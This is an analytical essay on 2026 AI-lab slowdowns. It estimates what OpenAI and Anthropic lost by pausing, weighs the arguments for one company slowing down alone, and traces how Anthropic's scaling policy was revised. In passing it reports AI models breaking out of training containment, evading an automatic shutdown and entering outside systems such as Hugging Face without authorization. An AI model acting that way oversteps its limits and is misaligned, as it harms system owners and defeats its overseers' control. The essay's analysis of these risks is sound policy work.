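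The 2% figure understates what OpenAI gave up in the whole slowdown, because it covers only one week and only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Computing for that work had already fallen sharply after the container shutdown on July 20, and most of the computing Astra used between then and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements. But the shift to other models shows the limits of restricting one model at a time. OpenAI observed that computing power stays valuable when new controls arrive, and that researchers find other uses for it. If the experiments on other models teach the company something about training better models, the real delay is shorter than it appears.

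### What Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a finished model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outside attackers could not simply buy it, but the restriction did not slow research inside Anthropic. In June the company released a safer version. Dianne Penn, a head of product there, called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

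A company that limits a release loses the customers it turns away. It can keep some of the revenue by selling to approved customers, and it loses less ground if its rivals also limit their releases. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that by September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept their most capable cyber tools for vetted users, so an ordinary business could buy only somewhat less capable ones.

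In August, Anthropic still maintained that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. On November 30, however, the company delayed pre-training of its next model until at least January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it.

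The delay affects pre-training, an early stage of a model's development, so most of the loss to Anthropic will come after this winter, when its next model would otherwise have been ready. Meanwhile, it can keep selling Claude Fable 5.2, which it released three weeks before the announcement, and improving models that have already been through pre-training. The size of the loss depends on when pre-training would otherwise have started. Measured from the announcement, the delay is at least a month.

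Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use older models for this research, and the rule as Lotz describes it does not cover safety research. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, and Amodei presented it as a small first step towards a speed limit.

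By waiting, Anthropic loses the new model's advantage over the one it replaces. If the new model would make researchers 10% faster, they would lose the equivalent of 1.4 days' work at their old pace over a 14-day wait. If it would double their speed, they would lose 14 days' work. The rule therefore delays research only a little while each model is a slightly better research assistant than the last, but much more if self-improvement accelerates sharply. The rule would matter most in that case, and a company would also be most tempted to drop it.

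| Measure | What it stopped | What it left running | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Reinforcement learning on the newest models for release | Research that met the new controls | 14 days |
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra | Astra work without the required security | Approved Astra work and other models | Until each job met the requirements |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and preparations to release Astra | Until August 28 |
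| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Sales of released models | 11 days |
| Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview | Sales to the general public | Use by selected organizations and internal research | April to June |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | The start of its next model | Sales and work on existing models | Until at least January 2027 |
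| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in capability research | Safety research, and capability research with older models | 14 days per model |

### How much ground a few weeks are worth

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how much it lost by slowing down. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. Outsiders can make a rough estimate from how fast the best models improve.

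Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, the institute found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a one-week delay equals about 0.27 points of progress and a six-week delay about 1.6. OpenAI's two-week pause equals about half a point, as does each of Anthropic's 14-day waits if the company loses the full 14 days. The September pause equals about 0.4 points.

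These amounts are small compared with the gaps that open when a company releases a new model. In its November 11 newsletter, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. By the same arithmetic, five points correspond to a little over four months. Yet on November 17, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

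OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly ready when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, because it could not have done four months of research in eight days. Much of the apparent lead therefore came from the timing of the releases. The index compares only products on sale, and a rival's next product may be almost finished.

Timing can also make a short delay look worse than the trend suggests. Suppose OpenAI had held GPT-6.2 Astra back for six weeks of extra tests. The trend rises 1.6 points in six weeks, but anyone comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during that time would have seen a five-point gap. Anthropic's lead would have lasted about seven weeks instead of one. A sales team would care about that gap even if OpenAI's research had not slowed.

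A delay in training is even harder to convert into points. The 14-point trend tracks the best model from any company, and it reflects larger training runs, better methods and more computing power together. Delaying one run by six weeks doesn't stop the other sources of progress. Researchers may find a better training method in the meantime, and new chips may arrive that let the run finish sooner. If the company would have had to wait for chips or data anyway, the delay might not set it back at all.

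Delaying a model can set back a company's later projects if it urgently needs that model for its next step. According to OpenAI, by mid-August AI agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. A company that waits for a better model may therefore delay its own research as well as a product. This effect is still limited because the agents often need human help. Over the previous six months, more than half of their successful tasks of four to eight human hours had needed at least one intervention.

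The trend may also be out of date, since Fable 5.2 scored above it. If progress were twice as fast as the trend, six weeks would add about 3.2 points, which is still less than the lead that disappeared in November.

Based on this estimate, a delay of a few weeks probably does not put a leading developer permanently behind on capability, as long as it keeps its staff, its computing power and the rest of its research. The company can lose first place for those weeks, and how much that matters depends on how customers react.

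### Whether customers leave

OpenAI's delayed model, Astra, sold well. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that Astra's launch got more likes on social media than Anthropic's launches, a first for OpenAI, but likes are a poor measure of sales. The freeze on new subscriptions to the $200 plan about a week after the launch is better evidence, since Siddiqui attributed the shortage of computing power that caused it to heavy use of Astra. A company that is turning customers away loses little revenue if a few others have already gone to a rival.

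The demand for Astra makes it unlikely that OpenAI lost a large part of its market by waiting a few weeks. Still, Astra might have attracted even more customers in August, and some business buyers may have signed long contracts with Anthropic in the meantime.

Switching has become fairly easy for individual users. When Anthropic's app climbed the download charts after its dispute with the Defense Department, the company offered a tool for moving a user's saved history from other chatbots to Claude. Its slogan was "Switch to Claude without starting over", according to *OpenAI Lobbied for Anthropic at the Pentagon, Then Took the Deal*. Easy switching makes a delay riskier because customers can leave within minutes, but it also lets the delayed company win them back when its model is ready. Those users were reacting to a political dispute, so the episode is weak evidence of how many people leave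 over a late release.

Rivals are also releasing models so quickly that any delay is conspicuous. The testing firm Artificial Analysis noted that Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Neon ranked third overall, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but as a coding agent it performed about as well as Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task. A company that spent those seven weeks on tests would have had to compete against four new Google models with its old one, and price alone would have given some customers good reason to switch.

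Frequent releases can also reduce what a developer loses by delaying. If a customer expects a better model from someone every few weeks, it has less reason to rewrite its software for whichever model is ahead today. Large buyers can use several suppliers through the same software and send each task to the cheapest model that can do it. A developer that releases late loses some of these buyers' tasks for a while, but seldom the whole account.

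### Google before ChatGPT

Google is the best-known example of a company whose delay hurt its competitive position. It presented a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 and let a limited number of people try it the following year, but it had not offered a general-purpose chatbot to the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. That December, CNBC reported that Google's leaders had defended their caution at a staff meeting. They argued that giving people false information through a chatbot would hurt Google's reputation more than a small company's.

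They had some reason to worry. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, then withdrew the public demo after three days because it produced convincing falsehoods. Google also had a commercial reason for caution, because it earned most of its money from advertising, much of it next to search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly could have threatened that business.

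Rushing to make up for a delay can also hurt a company. Google hurried to announce its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to some users in March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual mistake about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day.

Google eventually caught up on capability. In October 2026, its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, although only selected users had access. Catching up with ChatGPT's audience was harder. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by early 2026, about three times as many as in late 2024.

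Google's caution does not account for all of that audience. OpenAI had a popular product and kept improving it, and an earlier release of LaMDA might have failed as Galactica did. Still, the case suggests that waiting is more dangerous before a market has formed. In 2022 most people had never used a chatbot, and the company that introduced them to one became the name they knew. By 2026 the leading developers were competing for people who already used AI and could compare several products. In that market, a delay of a few weeks risks a temporary loss of customers. A delay that lets a rival create the next market, perhaps for personal agents that run people's affairs, could hurt a company much more.

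### Whether the pauses served another purpose

Some observers doubt that OpenAI slowed down mainly for safety. Some suspect that companies announce dangers to advertise how powerful their models are. *The Price of Safety Claims* (2026), a commentary on the August announcement, described a familiar routine in which a laboratory publishes an alarming demonstration and postpones a release by two weeks. But it judged this pause different because OpenAI had stopped training and left computing work queued.

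OpenAI interrupted work that the public never sees. Postponing a release would have been an easier way to get publicity, and it would have left research untouched. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI engineer, told a cybersecurity conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". He spoke in the same week that OpenAI announced the finding on Astra, before the August 18 statement about the pause. The September incident would have been even worse publicity, since it involved a failed automatic shutdown.

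OpenAI did expect some benefit to its reputation. Sam Altman said in September that the shift towards safety would have downsides but would be worth it to maintain confidence in how US companies develop AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The company had other commercial reasons. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. It also quoted Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, arguing that more researchers would leave OpenAI without a pause. If he is right, slowing down helped OpenAI keep researchers it needed to compete.

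The slowdown did not end OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that the company changed several benchmark results after first publishing them on September 3. Some changes raised Astra's scores, and others lowered the scores of Anthropic's models. The changes don't prove bad faith, since companies do correct honest mistakes, but they show how closely OpenAI was watching the comparison on the day it released Astra, which it had delayed for safety.

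A shortage of computing power, the other suspected motive, seems unlikely to explain the summer pause. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning weeks before Astra's release, and the shortage that closed the $200 plan came afterwards. Most of the chips taken from Astra went to other research models rather than to customers. The new monitoring also used extra computing power.

The September pause is harder to judge. It began about nine days after OpenAI closed the plan, when chips may still have been short. But it began on the same day as a security failure and lasted until the company had added two independent blocks on the route the agent had used. The incident explains both the timing and the repair work. OpenAI's figures on where its chips went cover August, so they don't show whether a chip shortage also contributed to the pause.

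A sincere pause can also be too short. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that the slowdown would survive commercial pressure. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. By her test, OpenAI's record is mixed. It restarted its largest run on August 28 after strengthening its barriers, and 23 days later another model in training got through them. The company's monitoring, which it had expanded over the summer, caught the model within 15 minutes, but the isolation and the automatic stop were not ready.

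Anthropic's delay gives outsiders much less to test. By September the company had confirmed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems without authorization, as 凤凰网 reported. But Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, so outsiders can't compare its length with the time a particular repair would take. Only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started pre-training. A company short of chips, or busy preparing a share sale, might have planned to begin in January anyway. Nothing in Amodei's essay suggests that this happened, but a company gives something up by announcing a delay only if it had been ready to start sooner. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic could check its earlier training plans, if the company lets them see those plans and publish what they find.

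## Whether a company should slow down alone

The delays of 2026 probably cost OpenAI and Anthropic little lasting ground. It is harder to say whether they made anyone safer, since a company controls only its own share of a danger that the whole industry creates. Many people who want AI development to slow down still argue that a careful company shouldn't accept a unilateral slowdown, meaning a delay with no assurance that its rivals will do the same. Their argument runs:

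1. Other companies will keep building more capable AI whatever this one does.
2. Those companies are less careful.
3. A company at the front can influence its rivals' practices and the law, and it loses that influence if it falls behind.
4. A careful company that slows down therefore makes the world less safe.

The claim that others would do the work anyway is called a replaceability argument. A 2023 TIME essay described the fear behind it, that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one might control the future. Companies have used the same reasoning. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Soon afterward, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training under certain conditions. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors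 are blazing ahead", though the company delayed its next model alone nine months later.

Critics answer that rivals hurry partly because the leader does, and that every company can believe it is more careful than its rivals. Some add that it is wrong for a company to put strangers in grave danger just because someone else would.

### When slowing alone lowers the total risk

Much of the dispute can be expressed in one formula. Let p be the chance that the company is the first to reach some dangerous capability, r the risk of catastrophe if it is, and R the risk if a rival reaches it first. The total risk is p × r + (1 − p) × R.

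The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of being first, and the risk is 10% if it is first and 20% if a rival is. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, or 15%. By slowing down, the company could cut its own risk to 4%. If its chance of being first drops only to 40%, the total risk falls to 13.6%, so the slowdown helps. If its chance drops to 25%, the total risk rises to 16%. Slowing down lowers the total risk only if the company keeps more than a 31.25% chance of being first.

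| Case | p | r | R | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 15.0% |
| Slows and loses some ground | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 13.6% |
| Slows and loses a lot of ground | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 16.0% |
| Loses a lot of ground, but rivals become more careful | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 13.0% |
| Loses some ground, and rivals speed up | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 16.0% |

Small changes in the rivals' behaviour can reverse the result. If the company's chance falls to 25%, the slowdown is still worthwhile if the rivals' risk drops from 20% to below about 18.7%. If its chance falls only to 40%, the slowdown stops being worthwhile once the rivals' risk rises above about 22.3%.

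The length of the delay matters too. If a few weeks' delay lowers the company's chance of being first from 50% to 48%, the company only has to reduce its own risk from 10% to below about 9.6% for the delay to be worthwhile. The replaceability argument is therefore weak against short delays that a company uses to reduce its risk, but stronger against a delay long enough to leave the company with no realistic chance of being first.

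### How rivals might respond

The formula includes only the danger from whoever arrives first. In Gan's model of three competing laboratories, each adds its own danger, so one that slows down always removes some. Suppose one laboratory cuts its capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, the share that would be best for all three together. Its rivals then cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that held all three to 0.06% would lower the chance to 6%. Slowing alone achieves about 27% of that improvement and requires the laboratory to nearly abandon the race.

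A milder slowdown achieves less. If one laboratory cuts its research share to 10%, its rivals go only to 46%, and the chance of catastrophe is 68%. If a common rule held every laboratory to 10%, that chance would be 52%.

When one of three laboratories slows down, the other two have reasons both to speed up and to slow down. They are now in a closer contest, so a head start improves their odds more. But each is also more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. If the first laboratory slows down only slightly, the others slow down too when the prize is worth more than three times what a laboratory would keep without winning it, and speed up when it is worth less. With five laboratories, the prize would have to be worth more than fifteen times that amount, so restraint is less likely to spread in an industry with more laboratories.

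Gan's model assumes that all laboratories are equally careful, so it can't test the fear that a reckless company would replace a careful one that slows down. But it shows how one company could help by slowing down, even if it didn't persuade all the others to stop.

A leader may also be able to reduce its rivals' risk by going slower. Shaya Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, makes this case against Anthropic, where he led a research infrastructure team until about August. He believes Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier and pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He also thinks it helped Chinese developers, who can train their models on the output of Anthropic's models. If he is right, the rivals' 20% risk in the example already includes some danger that the careful company created.

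### Every company can think itself the careful one

The replaceability argument holds only if the company is safer than its rivals, and the company usually makes that judgement itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the result the "Savior's Trap". Each developer believes that its precautions are better than its rivals', although at most one can be right. Each therefore hurries to finish first, which makes the race more dangerous for all of them.

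Suppose the company in the example thinks its risk is 10% when it is really 18%. The total risk at full speed is then 19%, not 15%. If slowing down cuts the company's own risk by the same proportion as before, to 7.2%, the total falls to 16.8%, even if its chance of being first drops to 25%. The company would have rejected a slowdown that made everyone safer because it underestimated its own risk.

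Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's position encourages this mistake, because the more charitably its staff judge their competitors, the harder it is to justify their own speed on safety grounds. He doesn't doubt their sincerity, and says he underestimated his own motivated reasoning until he left. By his account, Anthropic was first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing it forward as desirable. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) similarly argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

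Rivals' statements make it harder to divide companies into careful and reckless ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios. Still, a company's favourable view of itself may be correct. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique, CA23 (2026) concedes that Anthropic's models show less everyday misalignment than OpenAI's.

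Even a safer company needs a plan for using its position. CA23 believes Anthropic intends to build the most capable AI it can control and then pause, using its lead for alignment research. If current trends continue, CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would have raced for years to gain a few weeks of safety work.

### Amodei's "race to the top"

Dario Amodei gives a different reason for staying at the front. He wants Anthropic to show that responsible practices are possible and to make competitors want to copy them. He calls this strategy a "race to the top", and denies that it means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

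Recruitment is his main example. Many candidates join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure. Rivals can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its reports on risk can help the public oversee the industry.

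In the formula, this strategy lowers R, the rivals' risk. Amodei says a leading company has more influence in making others safer, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. The case for staying in front therefore depends on how much influence the lead adds compared with how much it speeds up rivals.

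The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic is making a poor trade. He believes it is racing both to build superintelligence and to improve safety practices, and is inducing its rivals to do the same. If even the best practices are "woefully inadequate", as he believes, the added safety can't make up for the added speed. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can raise others' standards from second place. He likes the recruitment effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice to please Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits value.

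Amodei offers Anthropic's record as evidence that it doesn't simply follow its commercial interests. In an October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, he listed its support for California's SB 53, its strict biological safeguards and its delay of Mythos, among other costly decisions. Calvin pointed instead to deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz accepted that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thought other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases. The sacrifices are evidence about Anthropic's motives, but judging the race to the top requires looking at what its rivals did.

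### Which practices have spread

Embedded evaluators are the clearest case. On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman replied the same day that this "is a great idea, and we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). OpenAI followed through in mid-November, announcing agreements with four assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

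Anthropic's example probably influenced the timing. But Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, so the company had its own reasons to want outside scrutiny.

In the autumn OpenAI led on a different practice by publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text and roughly indicate how much it learned in pre-training. Zarkesh describes such figures as among the most closely guarded information at frontier laboratories, and calls their release an "olive branch". Anthropic published relative figures for its own models on December 4, according to Mowshowitz's *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026). Closely matched companies can evidently adopt good practices from each other, so neither needs a large lead to influence the other.

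Safety frameworks spread more widely. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and METR counted twelve in December 2025. But governments had asked for them at the Seoul summit, so imitation explains only part of the growth. CA23 opposes Anthropic's strategy overall but thinks it has "probably" improved some competitors' safety practices.

The practices that have spread so far are mostly testing, disclosure and access for outsiders, none of which requires a company to build more slowly. There is less evidence that slowdowns spread. When OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic said it did not need one. Anthropic's own delay came three months later, and Amodei did not connect the reasons for it with OpenAI's. Google DeepMind meanwhile released four models in seven weeks.

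### Why Amodei favours slowing down now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls thinking that the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter made little sense, and asking what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

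Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI is increasingly able to help build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet. Today's models are also useful for researchers to study, and he believes that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk.

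Whether he was right about 2023 depends on how soon safety research becomes useful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that tracks the level of capability a developer has reached and the level it can handle safely. Racing raises the first and leaves less time, at each level of capability, for research that raises the second. On this view, slower progress after 2023 would have given researchers more time with each generation of models, including the ones Amodei now finds so informative. Gan assumes that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge however capable the models are. But his model starts only when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, so it doesn't settle whether the models of 2023 were worth studying for longer.

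Other critics accept the change of mind but think the action is too small. Amodei described Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his model's figure was slightly too low. The effect is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

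Lifland gave a higher rating to Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capability research. He predicted that applying the wait throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project believe that getting risk very low would take many years of slowdown. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China.

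Those estimates measure how long dangerous capabilities are postponed, but a company can also use a delay to improve its defences. Anthropic said its six-week delay was mainly for improving alignment and protecting its model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run the model. If this work succeeds, the delay could lower Anthropic's own risk while putting it almost no further behind its competitors. By the earlier arithmetic, slowing alone is easiest to justify under those conditions.

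Some commentators suspect that calls for restraint serve the leading company's interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing is dangerous but noted that Amodei called for restraint while his company was winning and preparing to sell shares. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) wrote that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", meaning a barrier that protects a company from competitors. This suspicion is more plausible for limits on the whole industry, which could preserve a leader's advantage, than for a delay by the leader alone.

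### The case against any slowdown

Others think AI companies shouldn't slow down at all, alone or together, partly because people would have to wait longer for AI's benefits. Amodei himself takes this argument seriously. He expects AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The economic stakes are also large. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

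The objection that slowing down would delay cures has less force against one company than against an industry-wide pause. If rivals would build the same technology anyway, they would also supply most of its benefits, so patients would lose little if one company waited. People who excuse a company's risks because rivals would take them anyway would, to be consistent, have to apply the same reasoning to the cures its slowdown might delay.

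The other reason is China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who opposes any pause, said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If one American company waits six weeks, the others can maintain the country's lead. But a longer slowdown by all of them is harder to defend, because the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for could use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or American export controls held it back. He proposes pursuing both, while Lifland thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary.

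### Responsibility for a danger that others would create

So far the calculation has treated a catastrophe as equally bad whoever causes it, but many people think it matters morally who does. In the case where slowing down raises the total risk from 15% to 16%, the company contributes 5 percentage points (0.5 × 0.10) at full speed and its rivals contribute 10. After it slows down, it contributes 1 and they contribute 15. Someone who wants only to minimise the total risk should tell the company to keep racing, but someone who thinks a company has a special duty not to endanger people itself could tell it to slow down, because its own contribution falls by four-fifths.

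The usual argument for racing is that strangers care about surviving, and the company's clean conscience would be no use to them if a rival killed them. But this argument depends on the company's estimates being roughly right. A company that races is certain to create some of the danger itself, while the benefit exists only if its rivals are more reckless and would take its place if it slowed down. Since the company also profits from racing, outsiders have reason to demand strong evidence for both conditions.

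Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), asked whether it is moral to build something so dangerous because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. He had no confident answer, but he was sure that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

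By Soares's standard, a company can't treat its rivals' speed as fixed. It would have to tell the public plainly how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Soares criticised Amodei for changing the subject when an interviewer asked in September whether AI could kill all humans. The company would also have to work for an agreement, even if that somewhat weakened its own position. Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic will find this easy, because every way of limiting the pace has real flaws and favours some companies over others. A company that distrusts its rivals can always find a reasonable objection to any proposal.

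## Promises to slow down and who can hold a company to them

A company that can always find an objection to slowing down might do better to commit to it in advance. Suppose the company with five weeks of cyber tests left had publicly promised, a year earlier, never to release a model before finishing its cyber tests. Its managers would now have to argue for breaking a promise, which is harder than arguing for keeping a launch date. The promise might also reassure a rival that is willing to wait only if others do, and attract researchers who care about safety.

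A promise to slow down changes a company's decision only if the company expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. In a hypothetical case, an early release would earn an extra $100 million, and outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out that the company skipped the tests. The company then comes out ahead on average unless discovery would cost it more than $200 million. A promise is therefore more credible when a breach is likely to be discovered and discovery would be expensive. A clear trigger and an outside check make discovery more likely, because it is hard to show that a company broke a vague promise. Lawsuits, departing staff and lost customers make discovery more expensive. These deterrents don't work if the company can easily rewrite the promise before the release, since it can then skip the tests without breaking its word.

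### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has the longest record of making and revising such a promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had its own requirements for securing and releasing a model. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it achieved a 50% success rate on listed tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication.

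If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its ability to meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". A footnote added that it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund (2026) wrote for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

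In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that it was "unilaterally adopting" its policy, and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part.

Over the next two years Anthropic loosened several requirements. In October 2024 it broadened the exception to its commitments. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

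The same revision extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, so that teams would not have to rush. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that under the old schedule it finished one round three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Anthropic also dropped a larger promise, made in 2023, to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It removed that commitment in March 2025 and activated ASL-3 protections for the first time in May. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a commentary from May, suggested that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises and complained that its updates page did not highlight the change. Anthropic had recorded the change in the policy's changelog, reasoning that dangerous abilities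 don't arrive in neat levels. Also in May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the main danger came from large numbers of users and not from the few employees able to steal a model.

Each change had a plausible reason, and some may have improved the policy. But Anthropic wrote, interpreted and amended its own rules, so it could change a requirement that had become inconvenient instead of breaking it.

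### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic deleted that language in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has one list of measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding list it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

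Protection against theft by foreign governments is now on the list of measures for the industry as a whole. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search those records for threats. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could complete them all and still be unable to stop a well-resourced government from stealing the model.

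Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make a case that it had mitigated the most immediate risks from misaligned AI. On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below this threshold, but wrote that it was getting harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one. The timing looks bad, though Anthropic had already volunteered to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on February 10.

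Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with two kinds of public document. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. By April it had met two of these goals. One was to launch security research projects, and the company has replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Anyone can check whether a project has started, but its start is little evidence that the company's models are harder to steal.

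The other new document, the Risk Report, comes out every three to six months. It covers Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and in it Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the company decides to proceed partly because rivals' models pose similar risks, it must compare itself with those rivals and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

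Anthropic must have outsiders review a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that an independent safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information.

The definition of "highly capable" therefore matters, and Anthropic has revised it twice. Under version 3.4, effective July 8, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also meets the threshold if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If a year's improvements normally have the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing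 power, a doubled year's improvements would need to have the effect of about an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

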